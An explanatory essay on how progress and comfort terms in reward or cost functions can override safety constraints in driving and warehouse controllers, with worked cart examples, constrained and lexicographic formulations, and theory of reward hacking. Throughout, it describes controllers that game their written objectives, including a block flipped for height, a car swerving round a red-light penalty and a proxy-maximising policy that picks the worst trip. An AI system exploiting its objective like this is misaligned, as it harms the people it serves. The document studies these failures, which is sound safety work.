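# When secondary reward terms override safety constraints in control software

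## What control software is told to optimise

In autumn 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped for school buses, then moved off before the buses had folded in their stop arms, because the software had calculated that the taxi might be in the bus's way. Waymo gave this account to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). No collision followed, and the sensors that detect pedestrians were working throughout.

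A car should keep out of a bus's way, but waiting while children cross matters more. In these encounters, the car acted on the less important aim. Other control software can fail in the same way because most of it serves several aims at once. A warehouse robot, for example, should move quickly without jolting its load or hitting people. But most of the field evidence for this failure comes from driverless cars.

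### Policies, rewards and costs

A controller is the part of a machine's software that picks the next action. In a simulated car it typically does so every tenth of a second, choosing how far to turn the wheel and how hard to brake. The rule by which it chooses an action in each situation is its policy. To say that one policy is better than another, designers need a number, and they usually get it from a reward function, a formula that scores each step of behaviour. The sum of those scores over a whole run is the return:

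G = R(1) + R(2) + … + R(T)

Traffic differs from run to run, so designers build the controller to maximise the average return over many runs. Engineers in planning and control mostly minimise a cost function instead, which is equivalent to maximising reward with the sign reversed. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) matched up these terms across fields and warned that, in all of them, a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

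Designers have two common ways of using such a formula to control a vehicle. In reinforcement learning, a program drives in a simulator for what may amount to years of traffic and adjusts its policy to raise the return. Once training ends, the policy can run without the formula. A motion planner instead uses the formula while driving. Several times a second, it generates candidate paths for the next few seconds, scores each with the formula and follows the one that scores best.

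Frenetix, a planner of this second sort, has thirteen named weights in its cost function, including those for acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), path length, offset from the lane centre and distance to obstacles. *PlannerForge* (2026), a framework for testing planners, offers Frenetix in five preset modes, including Comfort, Sporty and Safety. Each mode is a set of weights. Safety mode sets the weights for obstacles and for the predicted movements of other traffic to their maximum. The same five modes also work for a learning-based planner with seven weights of its own.

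If the formula ranks a dangerous path above a safe one, a planner will choose the dangerous path on the road, and a learned controller will have learned to prefer it during training. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) says that the limitations it describes in learned driving also apply to the objective functions of conventional planners. The mistake is probably easier to find in a planner, because an engineer can at least read the weights.

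### A typical driving objective

The usual form is a weighted sum, which multiplies each term by a fixed weight and adds the results. A generic version for a car looks like this:

R = w₁ × progress − w₂ × discomfort − w₃ × distance from lane centre − w₄ × collision

The progress term measures the distance gained along the route in the last step, or simply speed, and it gets the car to its destination. The discomfort term measures hard braking, sharp steering or jerk as a proxy for what passengers feel. The lane term keeps the car from drifting towards the kerb or into oncoming traffic. The collision term represents a safety constraint, a requirement the designers intend to hold however much the car could gain by breaking it. The other three are secondary terms, which serve lesser aims such as speed and comfort.

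Published objectives stay close to this pattern. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists collision penalties, speed terms and lane-centre terms among the most common reward terms in CARLA, an open driving simulator that many research groups use. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has four parts: distance along the lane, speed as a share of 80 km/h, a deduction for lane offset, and a one-off term at the end for finishing, crashing or leaving the road. *Mining the Long Tail* (2025) describes a reward with a penalty that starts before any collision, when the gap to other road users falls below a safe margin, and grows with the square of the shortfall.

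The collision term is often the crudest part of the reward. In its simplest form it is one fixed number, and Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this gives a minor low-speed bump the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. They also note that the number is hard to interpret alone, since its effect depends on the size of the other terms in the sum.

In 2019, Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka trained a simulated city car on a reward that Knox and colleagues later wrote out in full. Every tenth of a second, the car gained points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to a peak at 5 m/s, above which the points fell. It lost 0.5 times the square of its steering angle, 0.1 for the passing of time, 1 for leaving the lane and 10 for a collision. At 5 m/s on a straight road, the car gained 4.9 points per step, so the crash penalty equalled the reward from about a fifth of a second of ordinary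 driving. A crash also ended the run, and the loss of all later reward was probably most of the deterrent.

### Why designers add secondary terms

Arrivals and collisions are rare. At ten steps a second, a ten-minute drive contains 6,000 decisions, and a single score at the end gives a learning program very little information about which of them mattered. Terms scored at every step, such as speed or lane position, provide that information. Researchers use the term reward shaping for extra reward that guides learning instead of measuring the desired outcome, and it can change which policy scores highest.

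The justification for comfort terms is simpler. Knox and colleagues observe that an objective that rewards progress but ignores passenger comfort tends to produce hard acceleration and jerk, because it doesn't penalise either.

A learning controller can settle permanently on standing still if the collision penalty is heavy and the car still drives badly, because standing still is a fairly reliable way to avoid driving into anything. Designers respond with bonuses for moving and rules against idling. At least eleven of the studies in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* end a training run early when the car stays still for too long. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, give their simulated cars a small bonus for every step at 2.5 m/s or more in the direction of the road. Planners also need an incentive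 to move. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner with a collision penalty of −1.5, a progress weight of 0.9 and a comfort weight of 0.15. Removing the progress term reduced its performance more than removing any other term on one hard benchmark, although removing the collision terms reduced it more on a benchmark where vehicles interact more.

The secondary terms are there for good reasons and can rarely be deleted. A bonus that keeps a car from waiting too long at a junction, for example, serves a similar purpose to the aim of not impeding a bus.

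### Three ways to state a safety requirement

The most common choice is to include a collision penalty in the sum, as in the formula above. Enough progress or comfort can then outweigh the penalty, and the weights determine how much is enough.

A constrained formulation keeps safety out of the sum. The designer defines a separate safety cost C, say one point per collision, sets a limit d, and looks for the policy with

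the highest average return, subject to: average total C ≤ d

Training algorithms often enforce the limit with a multiplier λ, a weight on the safety cost C. The policy maximises return minus λ × C, while the algorithm raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The formula resembles a weighted penalty, but the designer sets the tolerable amount of harm and the algorithm finds the weight, instead of the designer setting the weight and discovering the amount of harm afterwards. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* covers work by Jia and colleagues, who built a limit of this kind into a standard learning algorithm. Because the limit d applies to the average cost, individual runs can still end badly unless d is zero.

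Priority ordering removes the exchange rate between safety and other aims. The controller compares options on safety first and considers speed or comfort only among options that are equally safe. Finely graded scores rarely tie exactly, so practical versions treat every option that meets a threshold as safe enough and use the next aim to choose among them. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a learned controller by Li and Czarnecki with four ranked goals (correct lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort), each with its own threshold. They object that the thresholds have to be tuned by hand and that a strict ranking cannot express that two aims matter equally. They suggest rulebooks instead, which are sets of traffic and safety rules with an order of priority and no thresholds.

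Ranking safety among a system's aims protects it only from lower-ranked aims. Waymo corrected how its cars behave around school buses by changing such a ranking, so that the new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying put.

Planners in practice mix these forms. *Mosaic* (2026) describes one that first discards the candidate paths it classes as unsafe and then scores the remainder by multiplication:

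score = collision × drivable area × direction × progress gate × performance

The three safety factors at the front of the formula run from 0 to 1. A zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, however smooth the ride, and comfort acts only as a tiebreaker within the performance factor. Above zero, the factors trade off much as they would in a sum, so a path with half the collision score of another can still rank higher if it performs more than twice as well. The progress gate, which discourages standing still, shrinks towards zero once a path covers less than a fifth of the distance expected at the current speed. The formula by itself therefore ranks a path that barely moves only slightly above one that collides, which makes the filtering step before it very important.

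### Specification gaps

A specification gap is a difference between what the written objective rewards and what its designers intended. The four-term sum above has one if enough progress can make up for a collision, because no designer intended to allow that trade-off.

Gaps between the reward and what people intended are hard to measure outside the laboratory, because the intention is spread across traffic law, company documents and unwritten expectations. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by using small artificial worlds in which the learning program receives a reward while the experimenters score it with a second, hidden function. Comparing the two scores measures the gap exactly.

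Much of the current vocabulary comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), who sorted machine learning accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by where the design went wrong. In one of their examples, a robot knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its reward covers only the box. They argue that the designer should have asked for something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They also discuss reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the written objective through behaviour that is bad by the intended one. For example, a cleaning robot might cover a mess with something it cannot see through.

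In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues report a catalogue of about 60 examples from practice. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task specification for such results, not the learning algorithm. They argue that a better algorithm can even make things worse by finding a bad solution that a weaker one would have missed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which Krakovna co-wrote, presents 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented by the scientists involved.

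In the vase and block examples, the designer left something out. Waymo's software included both aims, waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way, but the problem was in how they related to each other. That kind of problem is harder to spot by checking a list of requirements, because none are missing.

### Telling a wrong objective from other faults

A car may run a red light because it has the wrong objective, failed to detect the light, has a programming mistake, or had too little training. An observer may not be able to tell these causes apart, but they need different repairs.

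The objective is at fault if the controller would still do the same thing even if it perceived everything correctly and optimised its written objective perfectly. This test draws on a distinction that Amodei and colleagues make between objectives that lead to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data" and sound objectives paired with bad data or a weak model. It rules out failures caused by an undetected light or poor training. To rule out coding errors too, the test must use the objective the designers wrote down, whatever the program actually computes, so a minus sign lost between the design document and the code counts as a bug.

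Sisask and colleagues' work is a good case to try this on, because they reviewed recordings of their policies' failures to look for the causes. They trained the policies by self-play, with many simulated cars driving among each other on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then tested them in CARLA.

| What the car did | Likely cause | Would a perfect optimiser with perfect perception still do it? |
|---|---|---|
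| Got past a red light by swinging into the oncoming lane | The penalty applied only to a line across the car's own lane | Yes |
| Drove through a stop sign at an empty junction | The reward had no term for stopping there | Yes |
| Halted halfway through a tight turn with room to finish it | The training map had no such turns | No |
| Hit a light pole | The car's inputs did not include light poles | No |

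About 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected were of the oncoming-lane kind. In nearly all the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not. The stop-sign case is less clear than it appears in the table. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the researchers deliberately left out the stop-sign term so that cars would not stop needlessly at yield signs. The omission is therefore a specification gap by CARLA's rules, but hardly one by the researchers' own intentions for Tartu.

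Incidents on real roads can be harder to classify by cause. In July 2026 Waymo filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Perfect perception would fix only the second fault. The software update changed both the recognition of construction zones and their priority, so we can't tell from the repair which fault contributed more.

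## The arithmetic of trading safety for speed

In a simplified example, a delivery cart has to cross 100 metres of warehouse floor, and people walk across its path at one point. Its controller can choose between two policies, driving the whole way at either 1 m/s or 2 m/s. The slow trip takes 100 seconds and has a 0.001% chance of hitting someone, while the fast trip takes 50 seconds and has a 1% chance. The cart loses 1 point per second, which is the secondary term, and C points per collision. To keep the sums simple, the example assumes that the cart still finishes its trip after a collision.

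The average returns are:

slow: −100 − 0.00001 × C

fast: −50 − 0.01 × C

Driving fast saves 50 points of time and adds 0.00999 × C points of expected collision loss. It therefore scores higher on average whenever C is below 50 / 0.00999, or about 5,005.

With C set at 10,000, the cart drives slowly on this route, and the margin seems comfortable. On a 1,000-metre route with the same crossing, the collision chances are the same, but driving fast saves 500 seconds, which raises the threshold for C to about 50,050.

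| Route | Return if slow, C = 10,000 | Return if fast, C = 10,000 | Policy chosen | Fast wins if C is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −100.1 | −150 | Slow | 5,005 |
| 1,000 m | −1,000.1 | −600 | Fast | 50,050 |

On the long route, the cart is a thousand times more likely to hit someone than it needs to be, even with perfect sensors, no bugs and a penalty that worked before. With the penalty set at C = 10,000, each second saved offsets up to 0.01 percentage points of extra collision probability. Driving fast adds 0.999 points. Saving 50 seconds offsets only 0.5 points, so the cart drives slowly. Saving 500 seconds offsets 5 points, so it drives fast.

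The example is harsher than necessary because the cart must keep one speed for the whole trip. If it could slow down just for the crossing, the length of the rest of the route would no longer affect the threshold. But the same problem would recur wherever caution takes a long time. If waiting for a gap in a stream of people took 500 seconds, and pushing through immediately added the same 0.999 percentage points of risk, the threshold would again be about 50,050.

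### Limits and multipliers

A limit on the collision chance does not depend on the length of the route. Set at 0.01%, it rules out always driving fast on both routes, because the fast trip's 1% is a hundred times too high. This is the constrained formulation, which for the cart reads:

maximise the average reward from time, subject to: collision chance ≤ d

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) traces the idea to work from the 1980s. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) states the limit as a cap on the probability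 of ever leaving a set of safe states, which is close to the form of the cart's limit.

Folding the limit back into the objective with the multiplier λ gives the Lagrangian:

L = average reward from time − λ × (collision chance − d)

For any fixed λ, the term λ × d is a constant, so the policy that maximises L is the one that maximises a weighted sum with C = λ. What remains is to find the right λ. Let the cart drive fast on a share q of its trips and slowly on the others. On the short route, with d at 0.01%:

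average reward from time = −100 + 50q

collision chance = 0.00001 + 0.00999q

L = −100 + 0.00009λ + q × (50 − 0.00999λ)

If λ is below 5,005, the bracket is positive and the best choice is always to drive fast, while above 5,005 it is negative and the best choice is never to drive fast. The multiplier that solves the constrained problem makes the bracket zero, so it equals the threshold from the first calculation. Both are the number of seconds saved by driving fast divided by the added probability of a collision.

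The break-even penalty depends on the route and the traffic. It is 5,005 on the short route and 50,050 on the long one. If busier traffic at the short route's crossing raised the fast trip's collision chance to 2%, the break-even penalty there would drop to about 2,501. Algorithms that adjust the multiplier during training recalculate it for each environment, whereas C stays at the value the designer set. This protects the cart only while the adjustment continues. A multiplier of 5,005 found on the short route and then frozen would leave the cart driving fast on the long route, just as C = 10,000 does.

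Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed weights on these grounds. They also object on grounds of accountability, because relaxing a stated limit is a visible decision, while lowering a weight can pass for routine tuning. On the cart's short route, changing C from 5,010 to 5,000 looks like rounding, but it multiplies the collision chance by a thousand.

### What a weighted sum cannot select

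So far, some value of C has always produced the policy the designer wanted. That isn't guaranteed. Suppose the cart has three policies, scored in arbitrary units for speed gained and risk added:

| Policy | Speed gain | Risk | Score with weight w on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 4 − 5w |
| Bold | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

With a risk limit of 5, the moderate policy is the best single choice, since the bold one exceeds the limit and the cautious one gains nothing. But no value of w gives the moderate policy the highest score, because it outscores the cautious policy only if w is below 0.8 and the bold policy only if w is above 1.2. As the designer raises w, the cart switches directly from the bold policy to the cautious one at w = 1.

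On a graph of gain against risk, the straight line from the cautious policy to the bold one passes through a gain of 5 at a risk of 5, and the moderate policy sits below that line. A weighted sum can select only policies on the upper edge of the graph, so it can't select the moderate one. Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous example, in which a system minimises cos(x) while keeping sin(x) under a limit. The right answer lies between the two results that weighting produces, since the system acts as if there were no limit at any weight below 1 and drives sin(x) to zero at any weight above 1.

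Randomising changes this. If a fair coin toss before each trip decides whether the cart drives boldly or cautiously, its average gain is 5 and its average risk is 5. That meets the limit and beats the moderate policy. Paternain and colleagues proved that, in general, weights and limits give the same set of trade-offs when the controller can randomise freely, provided that rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare. They also note that the relation between a particular weight and a particular limit is far from simple, and that stating the limit is often much easier than choosing the weight.

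A designer may still not want to decide by coin toss. Half of the trips carry a risk of 10, twice the limit, and the careful trips don't protect a person in front of the cart on one of the riskier ones. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári observes that randomising is "just too hard to sell" in many applications, including autonomous driving. Engineers can make the random numbers reproducible, but after a crash somebody still has to explain why the riskier behaviour was chosen at random.

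The best non-random policy can be much worse than the best random one, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits can be computationally intractable. But Szepesvári cites a result that a problem with n limits always has a best policy that randomises in at most n situations, so a problem with a single collision limit needs randomness in at most one situation.

A designer who accepts randomising can't rely on a weighted sum to produce it, even with the correct multiplier. At w = 1, the cautious policy, the bold policy and every mixture of the two score zero. A program that maximises the sum may return any of them, including the bold policy, which breaks the limit. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy". The two-speed cart has the same problem. The 0.01% limit allows it to drive fast on about 0.9% of trips, which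 shortens the average trip on the short route by 0.45 seconds. At C = 5,005, that mixture scores the same as always driving fast.

### When the penalty arrives and what a crash ends

The sums above give a point lost in an hour the same weight as a point lost now. Many learned controllers instead discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t seconds ahead by γ to the power t, where γ is slightly below 1. This keeps the return finite when a run has no fixed end. With γ = 0.99 per second, a collision penalty of 10,000 points counts as about 3,660 points if the collision is 100 seconds away, 490 at 300 seconds and 66 at 500 seconds.

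Suppose the cart must choose between two aisles. The smooth one immediately saves it 5 points in jolt penalties, but leads to a crossing where the chance of collision is one percentage point higher. Without discounting, the cart takes the bumpy aisle, because the smooth one would add 100 points of expected collision loss to save 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per second, it takes the smooth aisle whenever the crossing is more than about 298 seconds away. If γ = 0.99 instead applies to each decision and the controller makes ten decisions per second, that threshold falls to about 30 seconds.

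The same effect appears in the theory of penalties, where *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) measures risk by discounting later failures more heavily, so a very late failure adds very little. Paternain and colleagues find that a discounted safety limit guarantees safety only up to a chosen time. The designer has to tighten the limit to extend the guarantee.

Discounting favours the risky choice when the gain comes early and the harm comes late. Here, though, the seconds the cart saves by driving fast are the last ones of the trip, so discounting reduces their value too. If the crossing is at the far end of the 1,000-metre route and γ is 0.99 per second, the threshold falls from 50,050 to about 9,930, and C = 10,000 is just enough to keep the cart slow.

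The second effect appears when a collision ends the run, as it does in many simulators. With C = 200, the cart at the start of the 1,000-metre route loses at least 500 points for time if it finishes, but only 200 if it drives straight into the nearest rack. Crashing at once is therefore the best policy until C is a little over 500.

If the cart instead gained a point for every metre travelled, the same crash would make it forfeit 1,000 points on top of the penalty. The simulated city car described earlier faced a loss of this kind. Judging a crash penalty requires knowing whether the rest of the reward adds up to a gain or a loss over time.

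Adding a constant to the reward at every step would remove the cart's reason to crash but give it a reason to delay. With two extra points per second, the cart would gain 1 point per second instead of losing 1. The slow trip would then earn 1,000 points and the fast trip 500, and a cart that circled the warehouse without ever arriving would earn more than either. The constant changes which policy is best because the cart's behaviour determines how long the run lasts. If every run had the same length, the constant would make no difference to which policy is best.

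### The case for a large penalty

A designer might respond by making C very large, which in theory often works. Suppose there are finitely many policies and at least one meets the limit. Once C is large enough, any difference in collision chance outweighs any difference in speed, so the policy with the lowest collision chance scores highest. That policy must meet the limit, because at least one policy does. For the cart, C = 60,000 would have enforced the 0.01% limit on both routes.

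The argument guarantees that the limit holds, but it doesn't guarantee a good policy. Among the three policies above, every weight over 1 selects the cautious one, which gains nothing, although the moderate policy gains 4 within the limit. Charging only for the excess over the limit fixes this:

score = speed gain − κ × (risk above 5, or zero if there is none)

The moderate policy now incurs no penalty and scores 4, while the bold one scores 10 − 5κ, so the moderate policy is best for any κ above 1.2. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for each update of a learned policy. If κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solutions as the constrained one. Ramirez and colleagues criticise fixed weights on the raw quantity and explicitly exclude penalties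 on the excess from that criticism.

According to *CSPO* (2026), which proposes another algorithm for constrained learning, smooth penalties such as the square of the excess typically match the constrained problem only as the weight goes to infinity. The square of a tiny excess is almost zero, so slightly breaching the limit nearly always increases the total reward. An ordinary reward function that scores one step at a time also cannot contain the excess, because it depends on the policy's overall collision chance, which a program has to estimate from many runs.

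For systems without randomness, Massiani and colleagues go further. They define a controller as safe if it never fails from any state where failure is still avoidable, and prove that some finite penalty always makes the best controller safe. Larger penalties preserve this safety without harming task performance. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) has a related theorem for controllers also rewarded for varying their actions. For any tolerance the designer chooses, any large enough finite penalty makes the best policy safe to within that tolerance. The guarantee from Massiani and colleagues does not cover the cart, whose slow trip still has a 0.001% chance of a collision, but it is a serious argument against dismissing penalties as guesswork.

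The first difficulty is that designers often can't compute the minimum penalty needed, as Massiani and colleagues concede. It depends on the largest gain available from breaking the limit, which the cart's designer could calculate only by knowing every route in advance. For any fixed penalty C, the gain will exceed the penalty if the route is long enough. With C at 1 million, a trip of about 20 km with one crossing would be long enough.

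Trial and error is a poor way to choose the weight, as Ramirez and colleagues found in a small experiment with a classifier rather than a controller. The classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and they trained it with 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest weights produced averages of 54% or lower, and the six largest produced averages of 75% or higher. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that gave 70%, but each attempt requires another full training run, which could get expensive for a large driving policy.

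Large penalties also make learning unstable. Suppose a training program evaluates the fast policy using batches of 100 trips. About 37% of batches will contain no collision, and in those batches driving fast looks 50 points better than driving slowly. The other batches include one or more losses of C points, so the larger C is, the more the program's estimates vary between batches. *CSPO* reports this problem as amplified variance in the gradients, which a learning program uses to update its policy. The approximation error in the method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues also grows in proportion to the penalty factor, so an oversized factor makes performance worse.

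The last drawback of a large C is that the controller may learn not to move. Suppose the simulator cuts off each run after 600 seconds, so that a parked cart loses 600 points. For a fully trained cart on the short route, C would have to exceed 50 million before parking scored better than driving slowly. But an untrained cart might hit someone on 10% of its trips, even at low speed. With C = 10,000, it would then lose about 1,100 points on average by moving, compared with 600 by parking. A program that learns to park at this stage may never gather the experience it needs to drive well. Paternain and colleagues warn that large safety weights can produce policies that are safe only because they never reach the goal.

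### Why a strict ranking has no price

The problems with weights raise the more general question of whether one number per step can express what designers mean by "safety first". The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove that a single reward can represent preferences between uncertain outcomes if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when the same step is added at the start of a history.

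A constrained objective violates the independence axiom, which says that if one option is better than another, it stays better when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. With the same three policies and an average risk limit of 5, the moderate policy is better than the bold one, which exceeds the limit. Suppose each is replaced with a coin toss between that policy and the cautious one. The moderate mixture then has a gain of 2 and a risk of 2.5, and the bold mixture has a gain of 5 and a risk of 5. Both meet the limit, so the bold mixture is now better because its gain is higher. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a different example, and show that constrained objectives can also violate the continuity axiom.

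Continuity is also the axiom that a strict priority ordering breaks. Formally, if outcome X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, there must be some probability p at which

p × X + (1 − p) × Z is exactly as good as Y

Let X be a safe 50-second trip, Y a safe 100-second trip and Z a 50-second trip with a collision. Continuity requires some collision chance at which a gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. With C = 10,000, this break-even chance is 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%. Knox and colleagues use break-even points of this kind to judge published driving rewards. If safety strictly comes first, there is no break-even chance, because the faster trip is better at a collision chance of zero and worse at any chance above zero, even one in a trillion, so no finite C can represent this preference.

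In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except continuity can still be represented by expected utility, but the utility may be a list of numbers. These lists are compared like words in a dictionary, so the second number counts only when the first ones tie. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) applies this result to controllers. If one outcome is so bad that no gain justifies any chance of it, and preferences among the safe outcomes are continuous, two numbers are enough. The first is the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second is the expected reward given that the system avoids it.

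This result is consistent with the proof that a large enough penalty works. For a fixed warehouse with a finite list of policies, some C reproduces the strict ranking, but no single C does so for every warehouse and every possible gamble. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

They also found that priority orderings have one advantage over constrained formulations. In a finite problem with discounting, a priority ordering always has a non-random policy that is best from every starting point, whereas a constrained formulation may not.

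The drawback is that safety scores rarely tie exactly. If the cart can stay parked, its collision chance is zero, against 0.001% for the slow trip, so parking wins however urgent the delivery. Shakerinava and colleagues say that such objectives suit only cases where the aims can't be traded off, and that these may be uncommon in practice. A safety threshold of 0.01% would get the cart moving again, because the slow trip would then tie with parking on safety and win by delivering the load. But the designer would again have to choose how much collision risk to tolerate, as with the limit d.

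## Why a proxy objective diverges from the intended goal

The cart's designer had an advantage over most engineers because a simulator can count seconds and collisions. Other things people want from a vehicle are harder to count. If the warehouse wants prompt, smooth and safe trips, the designer may be unable to score trip quality at every step and may reward speed instead, because slow trips tend to be poor ones. Speed is then the proxy objective, used in place of the true objective, trip quality.

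Suppose the designer has tried policies A to D below, and staff have rated the trips from 0 to 100. Nobody has tried policy E, but a training program could find it.

| Policy | Average speed (m/s) | Trip quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 20 |
| B | 1.0 | 45 |
| C | 1.5 | 65 |
| D | 2.0 | 75 |
| E | 2.5 | 10 |

Among policies A to D, speed and quality have a correlation of 0.98, and the faster policy is always better. Including E lowers the correlation to 0.06, because at 2.5 m/s the cart can no longer brake in time for people or take corners without shedding its load. A program that maximises speed picks E, the worst of the five.

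The staff's ratings were accurate. Speed tracked quality only because none of the policies tried so far gained speed by lowering quality, and nothing restricts a program that searches for speed to those policies. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) quotes its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

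### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write J₁(π) for a policy's average return under the true reward and J₂(π) for its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

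Switching from π′ to π then raises the proxy score and makes the behaviour worse. Switching from D to E in the table does this. If the set contains only A to D, no such pair exists, so speed is an unhackable proxy for quality on that set.

By this definition, leaving something out of an objective can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each truly worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Coarse weights can be harmless too. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, rewarding them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, equal rewards become hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen alone, even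 though the two rooms are truly worth only 2.5 points together.

These harmless cases disappear once the controller can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is hackable unless it puts all the policies in the same order as the true reward, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two, where the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action.

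Policies A to D in the table are unhackable, but choosing between them at random can change that. Suppose the cart picks a policy at random before each trip, using policy D three times in four and policy A otherwise. Averaged over trips, its speed is 1.625 m/s and its quality is 61.25. Policy C is slower, at 1.5 m/s, but has higher quality, at 65, so the mixture and policy C are a hackable pair.

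Policy C lies 67% of the way from A to D on speed and 82% of the way on quality. A mixture of A and D that uses D for more than 67% but less than 82% of trips is therefore faster than C but has lower quality. Speed and quality avoid such disagreements only if every policy lies at the same fraction of the way on both scales, in which case they rank all policies identically. This is essentially how Skalse and colleagues prove the result for controllers that can choose a policy at random once, at the start, and then keep to it. The proof is longer for controllers that randomise separately at every step, and it relies on the return being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state.

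The theorem still holds when restricted to all policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, or to policies that are almost but not quite deterministic. For a finite set of policies, an informative, unhackable proxy with a different ranking does exist, unless the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added this exception as a small correction to the original result.

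### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves only that a badly ordered pair of policies exists. The difference in their true return may be tiny, and a training run may never reach either one. The definition also counts pairs that hardly matter, such as those containing a slow, very high-quality policy that a program maximising speed is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A designer can't infer from the theorem that a particular driving objective will fail. But the theorem does rule out a general proof that a simplified objective is safe to optimise when neither the policies nor the amount of optimisation is restricted.

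Planners also rely on a second proxy, the model that predicts how other traffic will move. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem to such models and adds a limit on the damage. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and the model's predicted probabilities are off by at most 1 percentage point for any outcome or group of outcomes, the limit depends on how heavily future rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the highest possible return is 100, and the limit only rules out cases where one policy beats another by more than about 50 points in the model but loses to it by more than about 50 points in reality. With a discount factor of 0.9, the highest return is 10 and the threshold is about 0.8 points. A small prediction error can therefore do far less harm when the controller looks only a short way ahead.

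### How far a proxy can be pushed

Karwowski and colleagues examined what happens as a program optimises a proxy increasingly hard. They generated small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, drew pairs of random rewards, and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Because the rewards were random, the result shows that this fall can occur without a contrived reward, but the percentage doesn't estimate how often engineered objectives fail.

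The fall in true return has a geometric explanation. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to the direction in which its return rises fastest. Training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only move along it. Moving along the face still raises the proxy return, but it may lower the true return.

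This gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the movement is at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward, and the true return falls once that exceeds 90 degrees. That happens when

cos φ < sin θ

The left side is how fast the proxy return rises per unit of change in behaviour, as a share of the fastest possible rate. The designer can calculate it without knowing the true reward. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training should stop once the proxy return rises at less than half the fastest possible rate.

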